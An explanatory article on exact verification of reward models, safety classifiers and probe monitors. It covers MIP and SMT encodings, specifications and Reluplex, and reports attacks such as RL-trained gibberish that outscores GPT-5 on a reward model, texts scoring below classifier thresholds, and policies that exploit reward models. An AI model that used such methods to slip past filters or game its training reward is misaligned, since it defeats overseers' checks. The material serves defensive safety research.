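# Exact search for worst-case inputs to learned reward models and safety classifiers

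## What does it mean to find the worst input to a reward model or safety classifier exactly?

Reward models and safety classifiers are neural networks that turn text into a score, which another part of an AI system acts on. Training pushes a chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly, and a filter blocks a request when the classifier's score passes a threshold. Exact worst-case search tries to find the input in a stated set on which such a network gives its most damaging wrong score, or to prove that no input in the set makes it fail. It covers every input in the set, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The methods come from neural network verification, a field that adapts tools from mathematical optimization and from the checking of hardware and software.

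### Three networks that score text

A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences to assign a single score to a prompt and response together. It is the training target in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. People compare two responses to the same prompt, the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the reward model a proxy objective because training optimizes the score in place of the preferences.

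The fitting assumes that a judge prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded comparisons. This formula depends only on differences between scores, so a score of +17 can be interpreted only relative to other scores from the same model. The formula also constrains only the scores of texts in the comparison data, so the score of a text unlike any of those depends on how the network happens to generalize.

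A safety classifier, or guardrail classifier, scores text for harm so that a system can block or refuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at the AI company Anthropic, in which one classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more compute.

A monitor is a classifier that reads a model's text or activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) while the model runs. Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's activations. Probes take little extra compute because the larger model has already computed the activations. The simplest probe that Cunningham and colleagues consider computes σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. According to *Building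 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, probes began as a diagnostic for what information a model's activations contain, and researchers later turned them into active safety monitors.

For a reward model, the dangerous error is a high score on a bad response, while for a safety classifier or monitor it is a low harm score on something harmful.

### From tokens to a score

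Nearly all of these networks are transformers, or small attachments to transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in Meta's open Llama 3 models and about 256,000 in Google's Gemma. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, and each layer then updates these vectors in turn.

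Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the network computes a set of weights for each position over other positions, then adds a weighted average of what those positions hold to the position's own vector. This lets the meaning of a word depend on the words around it. In the feed-forward part, the network takes each vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The textbook choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

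A reward model has a large network, the backbone, and a small last part, the head. After its last layer, the backbone represents the whole text as one vector, h. In the default reward model Lambert describes, h is the vector at the final token, and the head is a single linear layer that turns it into the score w·h + b. A safety classifier commonly has the same structure, with a sigmoid after the head and a threshold τ above which the system blocks the text.

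The head is easy to analyze exactly, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing so. Suppose each coordinate hᵢ of the vector may lie anywhere between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. One pass over the coordinates finds the lowest possible value of w·h + b by choosing the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. The same vector gives the lowest harm score, because the sigmoid always rises with its input. However, a vector within these limits may not be one that any text produces, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn their worst vectors back into prompts. An answer about text must also account for the backbone, where every attention weight depends on the input and no such shortcut exists.

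### A number with a bound on either side

Here f is the score and S is the set of inputs under consideration. For a reward model, S might contain bad responses to a prompt, and the goal is to find M, the maximum of f(x) over all x in S. For a safety classifier, S might contain harmful texts, and the goal is to find the minimum of f. These are the same problem, because the minimum of f is the negative of the maximum of −f. The set S and the property that the score must have on all of it (for example, "never above 10") together form the specification. Defining S precisely is a separate difficulty when its members are "bad responses" or "harmful texts".

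An attack is any procedure that produces an input x′ in S, which shows that M is at least f(x′). A certificate is a proof that f(x) ≤ U for every x in S, which shows that M is at most U. An exact method produces both an input x′ and a certificate with f(x′) = U, which proves that M = U.

For example, let f(x) = max(0, x) − x be a toy network with one input, and let S be all x from −1 to 1. An attacker who tries x = −0.5 gets a score of 0.5, so M is at least 0.5. A crude certificate bounds each term separately. Both max(0, x) and −x are at most 1, so f is at most 2. This bound is loose because it uses x = 1 for one term and x = −1 for the other. Splitting S at zero gives the exact maximum. For x < 0, max(0, x) is 0, so f(x) = −x, which is at most 1. For x ≥ 0, the terms cancel and f(x) = 0. So M is exactly 1, and the worst input is x = −1.

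Solvers usually answer a yes-or-no version of the question. To check the property that f never exceeds 1.5 on S, a solver searches for a counterexample, an x in S with f(x) > 1.5. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the property holds. Repeating the search with different thresholds narrows the range that contains M.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field's annual competition follows the same convention. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof, and the organizers check its counterexample by running the network on it. A SAT answer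 is therefore quick to check, but an UNSAT answer has no equally quick test, so accepting it means trusting the tool.

An exact method is both sound and complete. Sound means that it never declares a false property proved, and complete means that, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that a complete method confirm every true property, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. The crude bound in the toy example is sound but incomplete. It gives 2, which is too high to confirm the true claim that f stays below 1.5, and it supplies no counterexample. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, calls this outcome a "don't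 know" state. Splitting at zero resolves it. The counterexamples an attack finds are genuine, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Most of the practical difficulty with complete tools is the time they need. The competition allows at most six hours for a whole benchmark, and a complete tool that needs longer scores zero, the same as a tool that stops without an answer.

If S is small and finite, plain enumeration is exact and needs no solver. Christian and colleagues asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. The highest-scoring token for each model is the true maximum over one-token responses. The number of possible responses grows quickly with length, however. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token responses and about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token responses.

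### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

A test set measures how often a network is right on a sample of inputs. One bad input barely changes that average, and the sample may not contain it. The largest classifier that Kezins and colleagues trained, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, classified 98.5% of 200 test records correctly and caught all 100 of the harmful ones. They then ran their three classifiers on 10,000 toxic records from the same dataset. Each classifier scored some known-harmful prompts near zero. Their lowest scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.070, while the Llama classifier's threshold was 0.80. The dataset is machine-generated and a few labels may be wrong, but these low scores turned up in a larger sample without any attack.

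Rare failures matter more in RLHF than they would if inputs arrived at random, because the algorithm moves the policy (the language model in training) toward whatever scores highest. The training run is itself a search for the maximum of f. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy came to apologize persistently, and training collapsed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and found policies with near-perfect scores whose accuracy had stagnated. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues more generally that a helper model is more exposed to exploitation when it directly supplies the main system's training signal, and that the main system's abilities also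 affect the risk.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how far a reward model's highest scores can lie from anything a benchmark shows. The experiment targeted the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. An attacking language model wrote a response, a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary swapped its tokens for others, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the attacker using only the scores. The gibberish averaged −18.15 before training and +43.78 afterwards, compared with +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. All 800 gibberish responses from the trained attacker outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so testing only random nonsense would have suggested that the model handles nonsense well.

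This is an attack in the terms above, so it gives only a lower bound. The best responses per prompt averaged +44.54, so the maximum over all prompts and responses is at least that, but it could be 45 or 450. The experiment also shows how much can depend on the choice of S. Zhang and colleagues shortened the winning responses from a variant that reads the attacker's token numbers with a different model's vocabulary, then scored the shortened versions. The average score stayed below the GPT-5 level up to 1,792 tokens, so a tester who stopped there would have seen nothing alarming in those responses. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about +7 to above +30.

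The maximum does not capture every harmful error in a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The classic error is a high score for an output of low true quality. The other is a middling score for a bad output that the policy already produces more often than the best output. This second error can stall training near the bad output.

A person trying to get past a safety classifier runs the same kind of search by hand, changing the wording until something goes through. Developers can run that search themselves before release, but a weak search makes the network look more robust than it is. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a survey of methods from DeepMind, notes that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Testing by attack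 therefore tends to overestimate how well a network meets its specification, while a certificate can only underestimate it.

### Where the aim came from in alignment writing

Paul Christiano did much to make the case for worst-case guarantees in AI alignment. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an outcome so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. It supposes an oracle, perhaps a human reviewer, that can judge whether any record of a system's observations and actions is catastrophic. A record counts only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations that it should have handled. With unlimited calls to the oracle, the solution is straightforward. Before each episode, developers run the system in every possible environment, add any catastrophic record to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until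 they find none. The procedure converges if the learning algorithm is competent and some policy is never catastrophic. The problem is that the exhaustive search takes exponentially many steps.

Christiano's substitute was adversarial training, in which a second system plays the environment and learns to provoke catastrophes. If it fails many times in a row, the hope is that real situations won't provoke one either. Christiano acknowledges in *Learning with catastrophes* that this probably cannot work alone. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research later tried the approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier that filters a language model's text completions, using a tool that helped people find its failures. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger addressed the same worry that a system can perform well throughout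 training and still behave unacceptably on some input.

By 2018 Christiano was listing adversarial training, verification, and transparency (which most researchers now call interpretability) as three routes to good worst-case behavior. He also distinguished benign failures, which are mere incompetence in a new situation, from malign failures, which are competent pursuit of the wrong goal. He did not think it necessary to rule out benign failures in the worst case. The distinction is less clear when, as in RLHF, one system searches hard for whatever another system's model of human preferences rates highest, because the search then targets even a small error in that model.

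Christiano described verification as the counterpart to the adversary's task: the adversary searches for one bad input, and verification tries to prove that none exists. The most naive proof checks every input, which makes it exponentially long. Verification methods try to find a shorter proof that still covers every input by assuming an adversary more powerful than any real one. Christiano saw two obstacles, complexity and specification. He thought developers might overcome complexity by training networks to be easy to verify and by requiring only properties that hold with some margin. Specification at first sight seemed to him more like a deal-breaker, because it is unclear what to verify.

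## What exactly should be proved?

Christiano's question of what to verify has several possible answers for networks that score text. Each answer specifies a set of inputs and a property to prove for those inputs, and a proof means something different in each case.

### Choosing the inputs

The simplest input set, the ε-ball, comes from image recognition. It contains every vector within distance ε of a given one. If distance means the largest difference in any single coordinate, the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. The points in a small box around an image are images with slightly altered pixels, so a proof over the box means that faint noise cannot change the classifier's answer. A proof over a box around a sentence's embedding means only that nearby vectors get the same answer. There is no obvious way to choose ε for language, and a small box may contain no sentence except the original.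 Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues found in *NLP verification* (2025) that the boxes easiest to verify captured the fewest reworded sentences.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines the inputs to check by word swaps in film reviews. Each word has up to eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbors in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. A language model removes substitutes that make the sentence too unlikely. A proof over this set shows that no combination of the remaining swaps changes the classification.

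Such sets are finite but very large. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, there are nine options per position and 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible sentences. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years. The film reviews had a median of 10³¹ variants. A box describes the same sentences far more compactly by giving, for each position, the smallest and largest values of each coordinate among the nine word vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors, 12,000 numbers define a box that contains all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences, along with infinitely many points that are not sentences.

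Choosing which words count as substitutes is a judgment about meaning. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighboring words the same vector, so that swapping them would not change the model's output. But following the links from neighbor to neighbor put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A certificate for substitutions also doesn't cover texts with even one inserted word, as *CERT-ED* (2024) notes. A broader set contains every text within a given edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies classifiers over such sets with a statistical method. For chatbots, a natural choice is the set of texts made up of a harmful request followed by any suffix of up to k tokens, because attackers often append strings that look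 like nonsense. Erase-and-check, a method with its own kind of guarantee, is meant to cover this set, among others. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² suffixes of length 20. A proof over all of them would show that none gets this request past the filter, but it would not cover a reworded request.

The largest set contains every token sequence up to some length, perhaps the longest that the model can read, so it includes every attack within that length. Most of these sequences are harmless or meaningless, so the property "the harm score is high" is false for the set as a whole, as it should be. This set is suitable only for properties that should hold for any text. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call these global specifications, whereas local ones cover only inputs near known ones.

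A proof can also cover a region of internal activations instead of a set of texts. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the final vectors that the backbone produces for known harmful prompts. A proof over such a box would cover prompts of any length or wording whose vectors fall inside it. But the proof concerns only the head, and the backbone determines whether a new prompt's vector falls inside the box, so nobody can list the covered prompts in advance.

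### Limits on a single score

The usual property to prove for a safety classifier is that f(x) stays above the threshold τ for every x in S, which makes sense only if everything in S is harmful. A related property, local robustness, requires every input near a given input x to get the same label as x. Since the label of x is known, one run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample.

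For a reward model, the corresponding property is a cap on the scores of bad responses, r(p, y) ≤ c for every response y in a set B of bad responses to the prompt p. Because training compares only responses to the same prompt, a cap of 10 may be strict for one prompt and lax for another. A more meaningful cap is the score of a good reference answer to the same prompt. The proof would then show that no response in B scores higher than the reference answer. Bad responses outside B could still score higher, and a training run might find them.

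### Properties that compare two scores

Relational properties compare a network's outputs on related inputs, or two networks' outputs on the same input. They do not require anyone to label texts as harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) tested several sentiment classifiers by adding phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. The sentiment score should not become more positive, whatever the original tweet said. In Google's commercial model, the score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

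Those were tests on a sample of tweets. A specification for a reward model based on the same idea would require r(p, y + s) ≤ r(p, y) for every response y in a set and every insult s on a list, where y + s is the response with the insult added. A counterexample is a pair of texts, because neither score is wrong by itself. Solvers for ordinary properties can handle pairs through self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats the pair of inputs as one input to a network of twice the size. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to check robustness and fairness.

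Boetius and Leue attach small hand-built networks to the input and output ends of two copies of the model. Suppose the property to prove is that a score never rises when one input coordinate rises. The input network takes two free values for that coordinate and sends the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other, so the pair is always in the right order. ReLUs can do this exactly, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The output network subtracts one score from the other, and the solver checks the sign of the difference.

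In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a relational property of a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The property is that deleting any combination of words never makes the network more confident in its original answer. They could verify this for 2.8% of test samples with standard training and 18.4% with training aimed at the property. Even this modest requirement has exceptions, since deleting "somewhat" can rightly strengthen a conclusion. Welbl and colleagues advise specifying only what is certainly desirable. The insult property also has exceptions, because an insult should raise the reward if the prompt asks for a rude line for a villain.

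Comparing two networks is useful for two-stage filters like Anthropic's, in which the large classifier never receives what the small one lets through. The small classifier should flag every text in S that the large one would flag, meaning that its score exceeds its threshold whenever the large one's score exceeds its own. Research on compressed networks uses stricter versions of this property. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives two of them, ε-equivalence (the outputs always differ by less than ε) and top-1 equivalence (both networks always pick the same class). Top-1 equivalence is stricter because it doesn't allow the small classifier to flag texts that the large one wouldn't.

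These comparisons can be hard to prove. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that leading tools struggled to verify that two identical networks agree. If a tool establishes only that each network's score lies between 0 and 1, it can only bound the difference between −1 and 1, even though the difference is always 0. Differential verification bounds the difference directly, layer by layer. *SimCert* (2026) applies this approach to compressed networks and gets tighter bounds because their weights stay close to the originals. That helps with a pruned copy of a large filter, but much less with a small filter that has its own architecture. Proofs are still possible for some networks of very different sizes. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a proof, which took just over 89 hours, that a network with 66,947 parameters stays within 0.6 of one with 4.2 million when modeling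 a dynamical system.

A strict relational property can also fail for trivial reasons. Two inputs on either side of a decision boundary may be arbitrarily close, so "similar inputs always get the same class" is false for almost any useful classifier. Athavale and colleagues require agreement only when the network's confidence in one of the two inputs exceeds a level κ, and then search for the smallest κ at which the property holds. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidence condition when comparing a network with its pruned version, which lets the guarantee cover large parts of the input space. For the two filters, the equivalent would be to require a flag from the small filter only when the large filter's score exceeds its threshold by some margin.

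Relational properties concern consistency, so they don't require a definition of harm, but they also don't prove that a model is correct. If the property is that a small filter flags everything a large one flags, a small filter that blocks everything satisfies it, and so does one that misses exactly what the large one misses. If the property is that adding an insult never raises a response's reward, a model that gives every response the same score satisfies it. A model can also satisfy it while giving a dangerous answer +50, and +49 with the insult added.

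### The objection that harm has no formal definition

Proving that a filter catches harmful text requires a set of harmful texts, but nobody can write down the complete set. Any proof therefore uses a stand-in, such as known harmful prompts, rewordings of them, or a region around their vectors. Kezins and colleagues point out that their certificates don't cover categories of harm missing from their samples, such as help with self-harm.

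A stand-in can also include the wrong texts. Casadio and colleagues wanted a filter to recognize when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. In one message, a user said they liked chatting to a human and asked "are you one?" A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. A proof that both sentences get the same label would therefore prove that the filter misclassifies one of them. Two annotators checked a sample of altered sentences and judged that about 88% and 85% kept the original label.

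One reply is that test sets have the same weakness, because their labels are also somebody's judgment about a sample. A proof at least extends that judgment to every member of a stated set, and anyone can inspect the statement and argue about what it omits. Developers can also choose what to verify so that mistakes in the stand-in do less harm. Harmless sentences in a region verified as dangerous get blocked, which is an annoyance, but a dangerous sentence in a region verified as safe is guaranteed to get through. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter should catch.

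These replies support narrow claims, such as "no listed word swap gets any of these 500 prompts past the filter", but not the claim that the filter catches all harmful text. The difference matters because an attacker has every reason to look outside the stand-in.

### The objection that no text produces the vector

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are supposed to represent. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, so a solver may return a counterexample that no user could type.

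For example, suppose one position in a sentence can hold either of two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the coordinates. Both words score 1. The smallest box around them is a square that also contains (1, 1), where the score is 2. If the property is that the score never exceeds 1.5, the solver returns SAT for the square, although the property holds for both words. But a proof that the score never exceeds 2 on the square applies to both words, because both lie in it.

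Adding points to a set can raise the maximum over it but never lower it. An upper limit proved for the larger set therefore holds for every text in it, but a violation found there may be at an added point rather than at a text. A shape that fits the texts more closely produces fewer of these false alarms. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses a simplex whose corners are the vectors of the allowed substitutes. In the example, the simplex is the line segment between the two words' vectors, where the score is always 1.

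The uncertainty can be large. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on film reviews and added randomly reworded copies to the training data. Under attack, the network still classified 35.2% of test reviews correctly, but the certificate covered only 0.3%, so the share that withstands every listed swap lies between those figures. Part of this gap comes from the boxes around the words and part from loose bounds inside the network. When they trained a network to keep the certified bound tight, it classified 75.0% correctly under attack, and the certificate covered 74.2%. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

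A proof over a region covers every text whose vector falls inside it, but these may not be the texts the developer intended. A box around listed synonyms contains every intended sentence by construction, whereas a box around the embeddings of a few sampled rewordings may leave out other rewordings.

How useful a counterexample is depends on whether a tester can trace it back to text. With word vectors, the tester can replace the solver's vector with the nearest listed words and run the network on the resulting sentence. If the network doesn't fail on that sentence, the solver can split the box by word choice until only real sentences remain, although this could take as many as 9²⁰ cases. There is no comparable method for a region of internal activations, so Kezins and colleagues had to rely on the low-scoring prompts already inside their boxes as evidence of real failures.

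## How is a trained network turned into an exact search problem?

After training, a network's weights are fixed and only the input is unknown. Each layer multiplies by known weights and adds known constants, so most of the computation is linear. If all of it were linear, finding the highest score over a box of inputs would be a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard solvers do this quickly even with thousands of variables. ReLUs make the network nonlinear because each has two linear pieces, one for "off" and one for "on". A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and the whole network is linear within each one.

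Two main methods can search these combinations without listing them all. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) adds whole-number variables to the linear program to record which piece each ReLU is on. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a solver for true-or-false logic with one for arithmetic.

### One neuron as four inequalities

Let h be the number that enters a ReLU and z = max(0, h) the number that leaves it. Suppose h lies between known limits l and u, with l negative and u positive. A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is off or on. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

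- z ≥ h
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ h, which together with the first gives z = h. The second then requires h ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and the first requires h ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes z ≤ h − l, which holds because h is never below l.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this form and proves it correct. It is a case of the "big-M" method, in which a large enough constant makes an inequality have no effect for one value of a binary variable. Some other encodings from the same period replace both −l and u with a single constant M. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the two versions, with M equal to the larger of −l and u. Both are exact, but the single constant is looser on one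 side unless −l and u are equal.

### A reward head solved by hand

Take a toy reward head that reads two numbers, each between 0 and 1, and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The numbers entering the two ReLUs are h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both range from −1 to 1 over the unit square, so l = −1 and u = 1 for each. The complete mixed-integer program is to maximize 2z₁ + z₂ subject to:

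- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- z₁ ≥ h₁, z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ a₁ and z₁ ≤ h₁ + 1 − a₁
- z₂ ≥ h₂, z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ a₂ and z₂ ≤ h₂ + 1 − a₂
- a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1

With two binaries there are four cases, and each is a small linear program.

| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs covered | Score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
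| 1 | 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 2, at (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 | 2, at (1, 0) |

The exact maximum is therefore 2, at (1, 0). Two cases reach it because h₂ is 0 at that point, so the second ReLU can count as either on or off. For the yes-or-no version, the solver drops the objective and adds a constraint on the score. With 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.5, the answer is SAT, and (1, 0) is a counterexample. With 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2.5, all four cases fail and the answer is UNSAT.

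### Why the limits must be tight

The limits l and u determine how many binaries the program needs. If u is at most 0, the neuron is off for every input in the set, and the encoder writes z = 0. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and z = h. Only unstable neurons, whose limits lie on either side of zero, need a binary. In one handwritten-digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, an average of 47,752 of the 48,064 ReLUs were stable when each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That left about 312 binaries per image.

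Tight limits also help with the neurons that stay unstable. A MIP solver begins by letting each binary variable take fractional values, which gives it a linear program. Suppose h = 0, so the true z is 0. Setting a = ½ lets z rise to 0.5 when the limits are −1 and 1, and to 50 when they are −100 and 100. With loose limits, the solver's estimate of the score is therefore far too high, and it has to examine more cases before it can rule any out.

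The quickest way to compute limits is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst end of each input's range separately. For x₁ − x₂ on the unit square, this gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper limit of 1 − 0 = 1. Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer of a network if the inputs vary independently. It becomes loose in later layers because it ignores that neurons share the same inputs. A slower method solves a linear program for the smallest and largest value of each h. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose state it has not determined.

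They also measured how much time each refinement saved on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Skipping interval arithmetic and going straight to linear programs raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits over all possible images, instead of the small box around each one, raised it to 58 seconds, not counting a one-time setup of about an hour. Replacing the separate l and u with a single M raised it to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes. All these versions are exact, so the differences in time come entirely from how the program describes the same network.

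### Encoding the choice of a token

The toy head accepts any point in the square, but a text can supply only the vectors of real tokens. To search over texts, the program needs a binary variable t(i, v) for each position i and vocabulary entry v, equal to 1 if token v is at position i and 0 otherwise. These binaries must sum to 1 at each position, so each position holds exactly one token. The vector at position i is then the sum of t(i, v)·e(v) over the vocabulary, where e(v) is the embedding of token v. This sum is linear in the binaries and always equals a real token's embedding.

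*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) uses this construction for networks that generate a sequence. The binary variables mark the token that the network has just produced, and the weighted sum passes that token's embedding to the next step. The limits for each embedding coordinate are its smallest and largest values in the embedding table.

This encoding removes the false alarms that boxes cause. If the toy head's vocabulary has only two words, with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them is the unit square, and the solver would find a maximum of 2 over it. With this encoding, the solver returns the two words' true maximum of 1.

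The encoding needs one binary variable for each vocabulary token at each free position. A fixed prompt needs none because its embeddings are constants, but a free suffix of 20 tokens needs 2.56 million with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 5.12 million with a vocabulary of 256,000. If each embedding has 4,000 coordinates, every free position also adds 4,000 embedding equations. With the smaller vocabulary, each equation has up to 128,000 terms, for a total of up to 512 million coefficients per position.

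Choosing one token switches off all the others at that position, so the search is smaller than the raw count of binaries suggests. The 20 positions allow about as many texts as 339 unrestricted binaries would. An encoding could number each token with 17 binary digits, but the token's embedding is not a weighted sum of those digits, so the program would need extra constraints to look up the embedding. Shortening the list of candidates helps much more. The 20-word sentence with nine options per word needs only 180 binaries to represent all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions.

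These encodings cover the input and any ReLU layers. A transformer's attention multiplies unknown quantities together, which linear constraints cannot express. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced one attention function with a piecewise-linear one and still needed quadratic constraints.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice: either h ≥ 0 and z = h, or h ≤ 0 and z = 0. The logic part of the solver picks a side for every neuron, and the arithmetic part checks whether the picks are consistent. In the worst case, the solver tries all 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these choices by building the ReLU into the arithmetic.

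Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may break some of the variables' limits, so the algorithm repeatedly moves a variable back inside its limits and adjusts others to keep the equations true. Reluplex also lets h and z temporarily violate the ReLU constraint between them, then repairs the pair by changing one or the other.

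The toy head shows how this can work without any splitting. Suppose the question is whether the score can reach 1.5:

1. At (0, 0), h₁ = 0, h₂ = −1 and both ReLU outputs are 0, so the score is 0, which is too low.
2. The algorithm raises the score to 1.5. Since the score is 2z₁ + z₂, it raises z₁ to 0.75.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.75, which is impossible. The algorithm repairs it by raising h₁ to 0.75, which it can do by moving x₁ to 0.75.
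4. Now h₂ = −0.25 and z₂ = 0, so the second ReLU is correct too. The answer is SAT, with the input (0.75, 0).

Sometimes repairing one neuron keeps breaking another. After repairing the same pair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into separate cases for "off" and "on". It also tightens the limits as it goes, which can settle a neuron's state without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest.

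Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its heading, and scores five possible instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

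Reluplex solved each of eight simple satisfiable problems in 2 to 93 seconds. With a limit of four hours per problem, two general SMT solvers solved none of them and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in a second each and timed out on every problem that required it to split cases.

The safety properties took longer. Reluplex took just under eight hours in total to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. After about 11 hours, it also found a real fault, an input on which one network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy.

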